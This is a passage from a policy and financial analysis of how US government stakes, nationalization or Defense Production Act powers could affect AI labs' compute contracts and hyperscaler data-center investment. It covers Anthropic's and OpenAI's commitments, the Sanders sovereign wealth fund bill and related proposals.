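The later years are less certain. At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by nearly three-quarters just to equal the average bill for 2028–2030, before paying any staff. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic cannot easily shed its compute. Growth of 47% in a single quarter makes the target look easy to reach, but a takeover might slow that growth,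 because some customers, especially foreign governments and companies, may not want to send their data to an AI model owned by the US government.

### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so the evidence on its contracts comes from its suppliers. A tracker described in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed compute contracts at $730.4 billion. About $300 billion of this is with Oracle, for the Stargate data centers, and $250 billion is with Microsoft, under the agreement that accompanied OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The tracker counts $248 billion for Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If Anthropic's share is its $110 billion minimum, OpenAI's is about $138 billion.

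These are face values, and some include optional purchases. For most of OpenAI's contracts, neither side has disclosed how OpenAI could cancel. The same tracker classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Outsiders therefore know much less about how binding OpenAI's commitments are than about Anthropic's, although OpenAI's are larger.

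OpenAI also has less revenue to support these commitments. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the Financial Times reported in October that OpenAI's revenue was approaching $50 billion a year, compared with about $70 billion in figures that had circulated a few weeks earlier. By the tracker's figures, OpenAI has signed commitments worth nearly 15 times its annual revenue, and Anthropic about ten times. Anthropic's ratio looks better partly because it counts sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI does not.

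Late payment would be one sign of strain. OpenAI's unpaid bills to Microsoft rose from $6 billion at the end of June to $7.2 billion at the end of September, according to dasTECHNO. That is about 66 days of Microsoft's sales to OpenAI at the third-quarter rate, which is not alarming for a large corporate customer.

### The labs' share of suppliers' backlogs

Backlog is contracted revenue that a supplier has not yet earned. Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $677 billion at the end of September. Sean puts Amazon's cloud backlog at roughly $578 billion on that date, and Cape Fear Advisors puts Oracle's at $664 billion at the end of August. Comparing the labs' contracts with these totals gives a rough idea of the labs' share. Amounts are again in billions of dollars.

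| Supplier | Backlog | OpenAI contracts | Anthropic contracts | Labs' rough share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 677 | 250 | 44.9 | 44% |
| Amazon (AWS) | 578 | About 138 | 110.0 | 43% |
| Oracle | 664 | About 300 | None on the tracker | 45% |

The labs' shares of the backlogs are probably somewhat too high, because they count the contracts at their full original value, while a backlog shrinks as the supplier delivers. Microsoft received $34.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI over the past five quarters. If all of that had counted towards the $250 billion, which is unlikely, the labs' share of Microsoft's backlog would be 39%. The Oracle and Amazon figures may also include optional purchases that the suppliers leave out of their backlogs.

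Microsoft's backlog includes long subscriptions to its business software, which need far fewer AI chips. The labs' share of its computing contracts must therefore be higher than their share of the whole backlog.

The growth in Microsoft's backlog over the past year supports the same conclusion. The backlog rose 73%, which implies an increase of $286 billion from about $391 billion. Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in October and November 2025, are worth $295 billion together. Without the two labs, the backlog would have been roughly flat.

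Google's exposure to OpenAI and Anthropic comes mostly from Anthropic. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is larger than its commitment to Amazon and runs for a shorter time, so it owes Google about 50% more each year. Google is also likely to get part of the later TPU spending. But unlike Oracle, Google has its own frontier lab, which could use any machines Anthropic gave up.

### Why the figures do not divide neatly

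OpenAI accounts for about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and over a third of its backlog. The two shares can differ because revenue covers services already delivered, while the backlog covers services contracted but not yet delivered.

Suppose a supplier signs a seven-year contract worth $70 billion and spends $40 billion on machines for it in the first year. By the end of that year, the customer accounts for $70 billion of backlog and $40 billion of capex, but no revenue. A year later, the customer has paid $10 billion, the backlog has fallen to $60 billion, and the supplier may have no more machines to buy. Anyone who judged the customer's importance by first-year revenue or second-year capex would conclude that it did not matter.

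Comparing one year's rent with one year's capex has the same problem. Amazon will receive at least $11 billion a year from Anthropic, which equals 5% of Amazon's planned capex for 2026. But the rent arrives every year for ten years, while Amazon buys most of the machines near the start and replaces them once or twice. Amazon also has to pay for electricity and staff from the rent. The 5% is therefore a poor measure of how much of this year's building Amazon is doing for Anthropic.

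Some of the backlog may never become revenue, and much of it will take years to arrive. As Sean stresses, a supplier earns the money only after it has built, powered and handed over each block of capacity. SB Energy, which is building for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas, reports a backlog of about $439 billion, which it calls "a hypothetical estimate", and expects to earn only about $1 billion of it within 24 months. Nscale had $103.4 billion of contracts at the end of August, of which $2.6 billion were active.

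If the state took over only the labs and then stopped paying the hyperscalers, revenue would show what a hyperscaler lost at once, but backlog is a better guide to its building plans. Microsoft could absorb the loss of a tenth of its revenue, since it still has cash left over after capex. Losing two-fifths of its backlog would be a stronger reason to stop building, unless other customers took the capacity. Backlog excludes pay-as-you-go customers and everything the hyperscalers build for their own products, which is most of what Meta builds.

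### Money flowing back to the labs

The companies that collect the labs' payments also finance the labs. In March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until the end of 2030 if it meets revenue targets and other conditions. The $20 billion limit falls by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside Anthropic's public offering.

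Amazon made a similar deal in April. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, while Amazon would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later. According to Zinner, the prospectus describes a further $15 billion of financing, available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity.

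Critics call such deals circular because the supplier invests in a customer, which pays the money back as rent. Google's full $30 billion investment would equal a quarter of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, and Amazon's $20 billion would equal 18% of the minimum it expects from Anthropic. Most of the rent therefore has to come from other sources, mainly Anthropic's customers and other investors.

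Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has committed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic cannot draw the money as cash. Interest is added to the debt each quarter at 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period. A billion dollars of rent deferred at 9% for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

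A government that nationalized Anthropic would probably lose much of this support. Google, Amazon and Broadcom have up to $77 billion of financing left to provide under these agreements, minus whatever Anthropic has already drawn and any cut in Google's contribution. Amazon expects shares in return for its money, and it would have little use for them if the government owned the whole company. The treasury would have to pay cash for bills that Anthropic could otherwise have covered with stock or notes.

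### What the stakes are worth

Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Preferred stock made up $92.5 billion of the holding. The other $146.2 billion was the value of old interest-free loans with a face value of $6.2 billion, which are worth far more than that because Amazon can convert them into shares at an old, low price. Amazon has not yet done so because converting them would take it above an agreed limit of 12% of the company.

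Under accounting rules, Amazon updates the value of its loans to Anthropic every quarter, but changes the value of its Anthropic preferred stock only when someone pays a new price for similar shares. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Amazon was valuing Anthropic at about $79 a share in one part of its accounts and $56 in the other. Anthropic, which records the loans as debt, valued them at $130.5 billion on the same day, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did.

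Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At that price, Amazon's holding would be worth about $289 billion if all the loans became shares. That is more than Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026.

The size of Google's stake is less clear. The agreed limit is 14.99%, which would be worth about $225 billion at the listing price. Alphabet's holdings in all private companies equaled about 31% of its yearly revenue, or roughly $125 billion, so the value of its Anthropic stake on its books was no more than that. Microsoft also owns shares in Anthropic, but the prospectus does not give the size of its stake.

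The stakes also affect reported profits. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI added $207 million to Microsoft's net income in the third quarter of 2026, after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, although its operating loss was only $693 million. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it might have to give Amazon, and it had to record the increase as a cost. Its cash flow for the half-year was a positive $3.9 billion, on Mowshowitz's reading.

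A seizure would replace the stakes with whatever compensation the law required. Until that compensation was set, Amazon's lenders would not know what one of its largest assets was worth, which could raise its borrowing costs.

### What a seizure would do to the contracts

Sean and Zinner describe several ways out of the three big cloud contracts, but none depends on who owns Anthropic, so on those terms alone a change of owner would release neither side. The full contracts may contain other relevant terms. Companies often forbid a customer to transfer a contract without consent, and some treat the sale of the customer as a transfer. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus, including a chip lease and its financing agreements with Google, Amazon and Broadcom, but Rijo's list of them contains no cloud-capacity contract. Rijo adds that large parts of the commercial agreements Anthropic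 did file are blacked out.

The effect on these contracts would depend on the form of the takeover. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, imagines the government taking only the two special shares that carry control of the company and leaving all other stock alone. Anthropic would remain the same legal company, with the same bank accounts and the same debts to Google and Amazon. If the state instead moved the researchers and model weights into a new agency, the contracts would stay with the old company, and the agency would have to negotiate for computing power.

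Porcaro also notes that the prospectus, which lists risks from rising compute costs to human extinction, may not list the risk that the US government could seize the company. If so, investors and suppliers have had to price that risk themselves. The suppliers could not block a seizure or control what followed, because most of their shares carry no votes.

Once in control, the state could honor the contracts, renegotiate them or cancel them.

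If the government honored the labs' existing contracts, the hyperscalers would receive the same minimum payments. The lab's own revenue might cover most of the bill, and taxpayers would make up any shortfall. The hyperscalers could finish the projects they had started, but they would still have to guess whether the government would order more, because a government that wanted to slow AI development could honor every existing contract and sign no new ones.

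Renegotiation could reduce yearly spending without reducing the total. If Google agreed to spread its $121.3 billion contract over ten years instead of a little over seven, its average yearly income from it would drop from $16.5 billion to about $12.1 billion. The backlog would stay the same, but Google would have 27% less rent each year to cover its costs. The state could press for such terms because it also regulates the hyperscalers and buys other services from them. But it would need their machines from the first day, so they would have bargaining power too.

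Cancellation would be expensive under ordinary contract law. A state-owned Anthropic would save little by no longer using Google's machines, because it would still owe the minimum payment. The state could refuse to pay and fight the suppliers in court, or Congress could change the rules. The government could also replace the contracts with ordinary federal ones, which usually let it end a purchase when it chooses and pay for work already done, but not for the profit the supplier had expected.

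If the labs' contracts were canceled, the effect on construction would depend on who else wanted the space. Microsoft says demand still exceeds supply, so it might soon find new tenants for finished data centers. Filling all the capacity now under construction would be harder, because the two labs account for about 89% of the contracts on AIStockWire's tracker. To replace the labs' $1.4 trillion in contracts, the next largest buyers, Microsoft ($70.9 billion) and Meta ($65.2 billion), would need much more compute than they have contracted for.

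SpaceX is an exception to much of this, because from early 2027 either side can end its contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. At full delivery, Anthropic would rent about $37 billion of compute a year from SpaceX, slightly more than its yearly minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. A government that took over Anthropic could end these contracts cheaply, but if it seized the company against Elon Musk's wishes, SpaceX could withdraw that capacity within months.

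### A safer customer or a less predictable one

The US government is better able than any lab to keep paying for many years, since it can tax and borrow. Its backing would be most valuable to OpenAI's suppliers, because OpenAI's commitments are many times its income. Oracle has about $300 billion of contracts with OpenAI, more than four times Oracle's revenue in its last fiscal year. If the Treasury guaranteed those payments, banks would probably lend to Oracle on better terms.

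Anthropic's suppliers would gain less from a guarantee, at least for the next two or three years, because the company already has the cash to cover its near-term bills and its revenue is growing fast. State ownership might even make it a weaker customer if buyers of Claude or the company's researchers left.

The government could always afford to keep buying compute, but its demand would be less reliable than a private lab's. A private lab has a strong commercial reason to keep buying, and a hyperscaler can estimate the lab's demand from the lab's sales. A state lab's demand would depend on budgets that Congress votes on each year and on presidents who may disagree about whether bigger models are desirable at all, so the government might decide not to sign the next contract.

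This risk falls mainly on data centers not yet started. The minimum commitments give Google and Amazon a strong claim to payment for capacity they have already promised, and a government that broke those commitments would frighten its other contractors. But Anthropic's signed commitments drop by about three-quarters after 2030, and for those years the hyperscalers can base their plans on little more than the labs' ambitions, so they could keep all their present contracts through a takeover and still decide to build much less.

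## Takeover proposals: which companies and businesses they cover

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a Senate bill in June 2026, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, that would give the US government half of every large AI business, including the data centers. The bill would also split the data centers from the search, advertising and retail businesses that help pay for them. The government would then own half of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, but none of its online store.

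Other plans from 2026 are narrower, and none would give the state a whole conglomerate. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (not the senator) would nationalize only OpenAI and Anthropic, and only if investors abandoned them. Members of the Trump administration have talked about government stakes in AI companies.

Munis (2026) reported that the Sanders bill had no cosponsors, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. But it is the only one of these plans with a legal text, which is precise enough to show what would happen to the money.

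### Which businesses count as AI

Sanders first named three labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an op-ed he wrote before releasing the bill. He conceded that a government stake would be "complicated" in a company where AI is only part of the business.

The bill goes much further, covering any corporation or partnership whose AI business has gross receipts of more than $200 million a year. Gross receipts are roughly sales before costs, so a company can be covered even if it is losing money. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $200 million in little more than a day.

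A lab qualifies if it develops, distributes or sells an AI model that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The Treasury would adjust this threshold each year. Companies that make chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, such as Nvidia and Broadcom, also qualify, as do companies that develop or build advanced robots.

The definition of an AI data center matters most for the hyperscalers. A site counts if it develops or runs AI models at scale. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts each. A large new data center with liquid-cooled servers would count even if its customers used it only for payroll software. Older sites with air-cooled, low-power racks might not count, and Amazon might have to divide AWS itself.

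The sponsors' estimate confirms that the proposal covers much more than AI labs. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders valued the state's half at $7 trillion, which implies that the covered businesses were worth about $14 trillion. Anthropic, at the $1.5 trillion price of its November listing, would make up about a tenth of that. Most of the rest must be chipmakers and the hyperscalers' AI businesses.

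Some businesses are hard to classify, and the bill leaves these cases to Treasury regulations. Microsoft sells AI models inside its office software, and Google puts AI answers in its search results. If distributing a model makes the whole product an AI business, the state would get half of the software and search income. Meta is even harder to classify because its data centers mostly serve its own apps and so have few receipts of their own. Depending on how the Treasury measured those receipts, Meta might fall outside the bill, have to split in two, or count entirely as an AI business.

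Sanders's argument for public ownership fits some of these businesses better than others. The bill's findings describe AI as a public resource because companies trained their models on humanity's books, art, code and conversations. That is a stronger reason to claim a share of the models than to claim a chip factory or a data center that Amazon built with its own and borrowed money. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, reports a related objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. DeHaven notes that the Norwegian and Alaskan wealth funds, which Sanders cites as models, hold income from resources their governments already owned or controlled. A defender could reply that AI models earn nothing without machines to run them, so if a state took only the models, the profits would soon go to whoever owned the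 machines.

### Half the stock and none of the cash

The bill calls its levy a tax, but companies would pay it in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more and give them to the government, which would then own half of the 200. The company's bank balance would not change. Its existing shareholders would bear the cost, because they would own half of the company instead of all of it.

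The government would receive half of each class of stock. At Anthropic, this should include half of the special stock that carries control.

A seven-member commission would vote the state's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if this reduced the company's profits. With half the votes, the commission could usually block a decision, such as a cloud company's plan to build a data center, but it would need support from some private shareholders to force one through. A company that handed over too little stock would owe enough to raise the state's share to 60%, giving the state outright control.

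The bill also bars the commission from using its votes in two competing companies to coordinate what they do, which limits how far it could manage compute across the industry. If AWS and Google Cloud both had spare machines, for example, the commission could not have them agree on which should stop building.

The promised payments to the public could compete with capex for the companies' cash. The bill would allow Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion on the sponsors' estimate, enough for a little more than $1,000 per American. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay their private shareholders the same amount, bringing the total to $700 billion, nearly as much as the four hyperscalers plan to spend on capex in 2026. The fund could instead sell shares, which the bill neither requires nor forbids.

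### Separation within 90 days

The bill's rules on structural separation would require each covered company to separate its AI business from everything else within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Only the AI business would then owe the levy. A section-by-section summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* states that the public would receive a stake in "only the AI business". Without these rules, Alphabet would owe the state half of all its stock, and the state would become half-owner of Google search.

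The separated AI company could not run any other kind of business. It could not own shares in a non-AI company, lend to one, enter a joint venture with one, or share officers or directors with one. No entity with another line of business could own it.

Read literally, that last rule might also stop pension funds and other investment funds from owning shares in AWS, since they too are in another line of business. Sanders presumably had corporate parents in mind, but the bill does not define "hold". Under either reading, the rule would prevent Amazon's retail company from keeping the group's stake in Anthropic, though that company could perhaps pass the stake to AWS.

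Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would create a whole new regulatory regime for the technology industry. The separation rules support that description because their requirements on owners, directors and joint ventures would bind every covered company for as long as the law lasted, whereas the levy is a single large transfer of shares.

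Amazon would have to divide its staff, buildings, contracts and debts between two companies within ninety days. The bill is unclear about what happens if a company misses the deadline. One clause delays the levy until the separation is complete, but another imposes it on that date on the separated company, which might not exist yet.

The bill also doesn't set terms for dividing the parent's cash and debts. Amazon's shareholders would keep all of the retail company but only half of AWS, so they would save 50 cents for each dollar of cash that Amazon moved from AWS to retail before the levy, and for each dollar of debt it put into AWS instead of retail. Amazon had $143.1 billion in cash and securities and $122.6 billion of long-term debt at the end of March (Amazon 2026). Unless the Treasury stopped it, Amazon would have good reason to leave most of the cash with retail and most of the debt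 with AWS.

### What money could still cross the line

After separation, some advertising income would still reach the data centers as rent. Google's search company would still need machines to answer queries, and it could rent them from the new AI company. The bill accounts for this kind of trade by requiring businesses that buy large amounts of AI services or equipment to report their purchases to the tax authorities.

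The ban on credit stops the AI company from lending to other businesses, but does not clearly stop other businesses from lending to the AI company. As written, Google's search company could use its advertising profits to buy the AI company's bonds.

A separate search company would have much less reason to fund data centers than Alphabet has now. Alphabet builds them partly because it will keep whatever they earn. The search company would get only interest on its loan, and could compare that with other investments or buy back its own shares instead. It also could not easily start again with its own data centers, because once its new AI business passed $200 million in receipts, it would have 90 days to separate that business too, and the state would take half. The bill would therefore leave the advertising money in private hands but remove most of the owners' reasons for spending it on compute.

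### Could AWS pay its own way?

AWS is the best candidate for a standalone cloud company because it is large and profitable and Amazon reports its results separately. In the third quarter of 2026, its capital spending was nearly three times its operating income.

This comparison understates the cash AWS has available for new machines, though, because operating income is calculated after subtracting depreciation, which is mostly for machines AWS has already paid for. The table adds depreciation back to give a better estimate for three quarters, in billions of dollars. The figures for the first two quarters come from Amazon's filing. For the third, the operating income comes from Amazon's earnings release and the spending is Fitzgerald's figure.

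| | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS operating income | 11.5 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| Depreciation | 4.4 | 7.3 | About 9.4 |
| Cash before interest and tax | 15.9 | 21.4 | About 27 |
| Spending on property and equipment | 20.5 | 41.5 | 51.1 |
| Shortfall | 4.5 | 20.1 | About 24 |
| Share of spending covered | 78% | 52% | About 53% |

The last depreciation figure is an estimate that assumes AWS's depreciation kept growing at 66% a year, its rate in the first quarter. AWS's capital spending is uncertain too. AWS accounted for 76% of Amazon's additions to property and equipment in the first quarter. If it had the same share of the company's $75.9 billion of capex in the third quarter, it spent about $58 billion and fell about $30 billion short. Spending was also unusually high that quarter. 陆 (2026), in *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街*, reports that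 Amazon's total capex was only $53.1 billion in the second quarter.

Other adjustments would not change AWS's shortfall much. Stock pay uses no cash, so some of it should be added back to AWS's cash flow, but all of Amazon's stock pay in the first quarter came to $4.0 billion, a fifth of the shortfall. Taxes would widen the shortfall, but the whole company paid only $1.3 billion in cash income taxes that quarter.

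AWS can therefore pay for roughly half of what it builds. Using only its own cash, it could still spend about $27 billion a quarter, more than it spent in early 2025. It would grow, but far more slowly than Amazon now plans.

Amazon's retail business covers little of AWS's shortfall. In the first quarter of 2026, the two retail segments, which include advertising, had operating income of $9.7 billion and depreciation of $5.6 billion. They spent $12.9 billion on warehouses, robots and other equipment, which left about $2.4 billion, enough to pay for only about an eighth of the shortfall. Amazon also sold $53.8 billion of notes in March. If AWS were separated from Amazon, it would therefore lose little direct subsidy from shoppers and advertisers, but it would lose the backing of the whole company when it borrowed.

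AWS might eventually generate enough cash to cover its spending. Its operating income rose 55% in the year to the third quarter, Xinhua reported. If its cash grew by 40% a year, in line with Amazon's forecast for AWS sales, it would reach about $53 billion a quarter in autumn 2028, just above Fitzgerald's figure for its spending in autumn 2026. That would be enough only if AWS held its building at the 2026 level, and Amazon intends to spend significantly more in 2027.

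### Borrowing and selling shares

Few fast-growing companies pay for everything from their own cash, and a stand-alone AWS could borrow to cover its shortfall of $24 billion a quarter, or $96 billion a year. At an illustrative interest rate of 5%, each year's borrowing would add $4.8 billion to its yearly costs. After three years, interest on the new debt would be $14.4 billion a year, about a fifth of AWS's current operating income, which is running at about $71 billion a year. A growing company could probably bear that.

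Lenders have been eager to lend to Amazon. The notes it sold in March have stated interest rates between 2.5% and about 6% and terms of up to 50 years. They have no financial covenants, which are limits that lenders place on a borrower's finances. 鲍 reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company could fund its building plans. In both cases, though, investors were assessing Amazon as a whole.

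If AWS borrowed on its own, lenders would look harder at its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for roughly two-fifths of its backlog, and under the Sanders bill the state would own half of each of them as well. The bill also forbids the new fund from rescuing an AI company that is insolvent or about to fail. Congress could still vote other money for a rescue, but lenders could not count on it. They would probably charge AWS more interest than they charge Amazon, but they would be very unlikely to refuse to lend to such a profitable business.

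Selling new shares would be much harder for a covered company, because each time it issued any after the first levy, it would have to give the state an equal number for free.

Suppose a separated cloud company is worth $1 trillion, and the state and private shareholders own $500 billion each. It sells $50 billion of new shares to build a data center that is worth exactly what it cost, so the company is now worth $1.05 trillion. The state received free matching shares, so it still owns half, or $525 billion. The new investors own the $50 billion they paid for. The old private shareholders are left with $475 billion, a loss of $25 billion, even though the investment broke even.

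The old shareholders would break even only if the data center were worth $100 billion, twice its cost. If the company borrowed the $50 billion instead, they would lose nothing, because the state would bear half of the debt as well as own half of the data center. Private shareholders would therefore push the company to borrow, and a company that relied on debt alone would have to stop building sooner if its business weakened.

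The same rule would apply to employee shares, which AI companies use heavily as pay. A company that wanted to avoid matching those shares would have to pay staff in cash, leaving less for chips. The rule would also apply if Amazon turned its old loans to Anthropic into stock.

### The other hyperscalers after a split

Alphabet's data centers would depend more on their former parent. Google Cloud's operating income was $11.1 billion in the third quarter. Adding all of Alphabet's depreciation, including the part that belongs to search, gives $19.5 billion, or 38% of Alphabet's capex. The separated company would also have to pay for Google DeepMind's research. Whether it could cover its spending would depend largely on how much rent the search company paid. While both are parts of Alphabet, the rent matters little to shareholders. After a split, the search company would bargain for the lowest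 rent it could get, and it could rent from AWS instead.

Separation would be hardest for Meta, because its compute company would have one large customer, its former parent, and few others. The new company could borrow cheaply only if Facebook and Instagram signed long contracts to use its machines, and those contracts might restore much of the link that the bill is meant to cut.

Outsiders cannot run the same test on Microsoft because it does not report Azure's profit separately. Separating Azure from the rest of Microsoft would leave some or all of the company's software income outside the cloud business.

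A split would therefore hurt AWS least, and the companies that rely most on advertising would lose the most. AWS might keep expanding its AI compute while Google and Meta slowed down.

### Nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic after a crash

Senator Sanders wants the public to share in a boom, whereas Schneier and Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026) that the labs may never make lasting profits, because models go out of date within months and open-source and Chinese competitors give away similar ones. If investors reached the same conclusion, the two companies would collapse, and Schneier and Sanders want the government to nationalize them in that case.

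They would divide each company in two. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress. Computing would become a public utility, like water or electricity, with local or regional owners. Regulators would limit its prices but let it raise money for new equipment.

The plan does not cover the hyperscalers, which is a problem for its computing half. The labs rent most of their machines, so a utility made from their computing operations would start with many leases and few data centers, and most of its bills would go to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It could charge its customers enough to cover the rent, but the hyperscalers would still own the machines and decide whether to build more. For the utility to own its data centers, the government would have to buy or build them.

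The paper notes that Congress already manages a $200 billion research and development portfolio. Anthropic's commitments for just the 12 months after September 2026 equal more than a third of that amount, and the four hyperscalers' planned capex for 2026 is more than three and a half times the size of the portfolio.

Schneier and Sanders, however, do not want to match that spending. They would replace rival training runs with scientific cooperation and limit training resources according to the cost of training and its benefit to the public. If the government needed far less compute, it would matter less that the takeover did not include advertising and retail cash. The plan has trouble only if the public labs must also keep pace with private ones at Google and Meta, which would still have that cash.

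The effects of a takeover also depend on when it happens. In the paper's crash scenario, lenders and shareholders would already have turned against AI, and the hyperscalers would probably have cut their building plans before the government acted. A takeover at that point could hardly have caused the cuts, and finished data centers might be cheap to rent. That crash had not happened by Anthropic's record listing in November 2026.

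### Stakes in the labs

The Trump administration's ideas are looser. President Trump is interested in shares of the leading labs. Semafor, cited by Munis, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favors a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would use shares in AI companies to fund Trump Accounts, a savings program for children. Trump ordered plans for a wealth fund in February 2025, but Leddy says he did not give AI as a reason. DeHaven says that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one.

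A stake in a lab would give the government a claim on very little of the money that pays for compute. The lab would have more cash to rent machines if the government bought new shares, but not if the government received them free, as under the Sanders levy.

DeHaven's main objection to public ownership is that the government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. It also buys from them, taxes them and may investigate or prosecute them. The conflict of interest would grow as a takeover covered more companies. A government with shares in one lab might favor it over its rivals. Under the Sanders bill, the government would own half of the labs, the companies that rent them computing power and the makers of their chips, so almost any decision about power supplies, exports or safety would affect the value of its own holdings. Hyperscalers would have to guess whether the government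 would protect their investments or use its influence to hold down the prices they charge labs.

The table compares the plans by what each would put inside the boundary.

| Plan | Companies covered | State's share | Cash inside the boundary | Cash outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Labs, AI cloud companies, AI chipmakers and robot makers with more than $200 million in AI receipts | Half | Sales and rent of the AI businesses; chipmakers' AI profits | Search, advertising and retail income, except what crosses as rent or loans; some office software income, depending on Treasury rules |
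| Schneier and Sanders | OpenAI and Anthropic, if markets reject them | All | The two labs' sales and any cash they have left | All the hyperscalers' income, including cloud |
| Trump administration stakes | Leading labs, with no settled list | Not settled | The state's part of any lab dividends | All the hyperscalers' income, including cloud |

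## Legal powers: what the state could compel, tax or buy

None of these takeover plans is law, so a president who wanted more compute now would have to rely on existing statutes. The most useful is the Defense Production Act, which can put the government ahead of a company's other customers for computing power, though the government has to pay for what it uses. No federal statute clearly lets a president make Amazon spend its own money on another data center.

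Congress has wider powers. It could tax the companies, sign long contracts with them, or authorize the government to seize them if it compensates their owners. The table shows what each power reaches.

| Power | Compute | Assets | The company's cash | Decision to keep investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Yes, for pay | No | No | No |
| Allocation of scarce goods | Yes, on terms the president sets | No | No | No |
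| Defense Production Act loans and purchase commitments | New supply | No | No, they add public money | Encourage it |
| Seizure with compensation | Yes | Yes | Only by paying the same amount back | Passes to the state |
| Tax | No | No | Yes | Weaken it, by an amount that depends on the design |
| Long-term purchase contract | Yes, as a customer | No | No, it adds public money | Encourages it |
| Special share | Only through votes | No | Only through votes | Can block cuts |

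### How the Defense Production Act works

Suppose the Pentagon wants to rent 50,000 chips from Google for a training run. It can place a priority order, which Google has to fill before its other orders. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president impose such an order on anyone "he finds to be capable" of performing it. If Anthropic had booked those chips, it would have to wait, and the Defense Production Act protects Google from paying damages for a delay caused by the order.

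Google would still be paid for filling a priority order under the Defense Production Act. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, a company may by default refuse a priority order for a service it does not perform, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms. The Commerce Department can override both defaults. Rozenshtein describes priority orders as a routine part of defense buying, including for software.

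Google would also have to pass the priority on to its suppliers, and this could move an order for chips or transformers up the queue. That would speed up a data center that someone had already decided to pay for.

Allocation goes further by letting the president decide how much of a scarce good each user gets and on what conditions, as the government did with aluminum and copper during the Korean War. For AI, the president might reserve a third of every cloud company's chips for a state-owned lab. The president would first have to find that the good was scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government could not meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War, so it is hard to predict what courts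 would allow.

Title III is the part of the Act meant to create new capacity. It lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and purchase commitments, which are promises to buy a product once a company can make it. The budget for this is tiny compared with what the hyperscalers spend. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) reports that President Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries in October 2026. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent that much on capex about every hour and a half in the third quarter.

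Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That would cover less than six days of the four companies' capex at the third-quarter rate. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, mainly for things like minerals, chemicals and missiles. The full amount would cover about two weeks. Congress normally has to pass a law before purchases and subsidies to fix a single shortage can total more than $50 million. For loans above that amount, the president normally only has to notify the responsible committees.

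### The Act expires on December 11 unless Congress renews it

As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force for only six more days. It was due to expire on September 30, but Congress extended it in a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026), which the president signed on September 2 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). As of November 30, Congress had not passed another funding measure, but senators expected one that would last into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Lawmakers could use that measure to extend the Act again.

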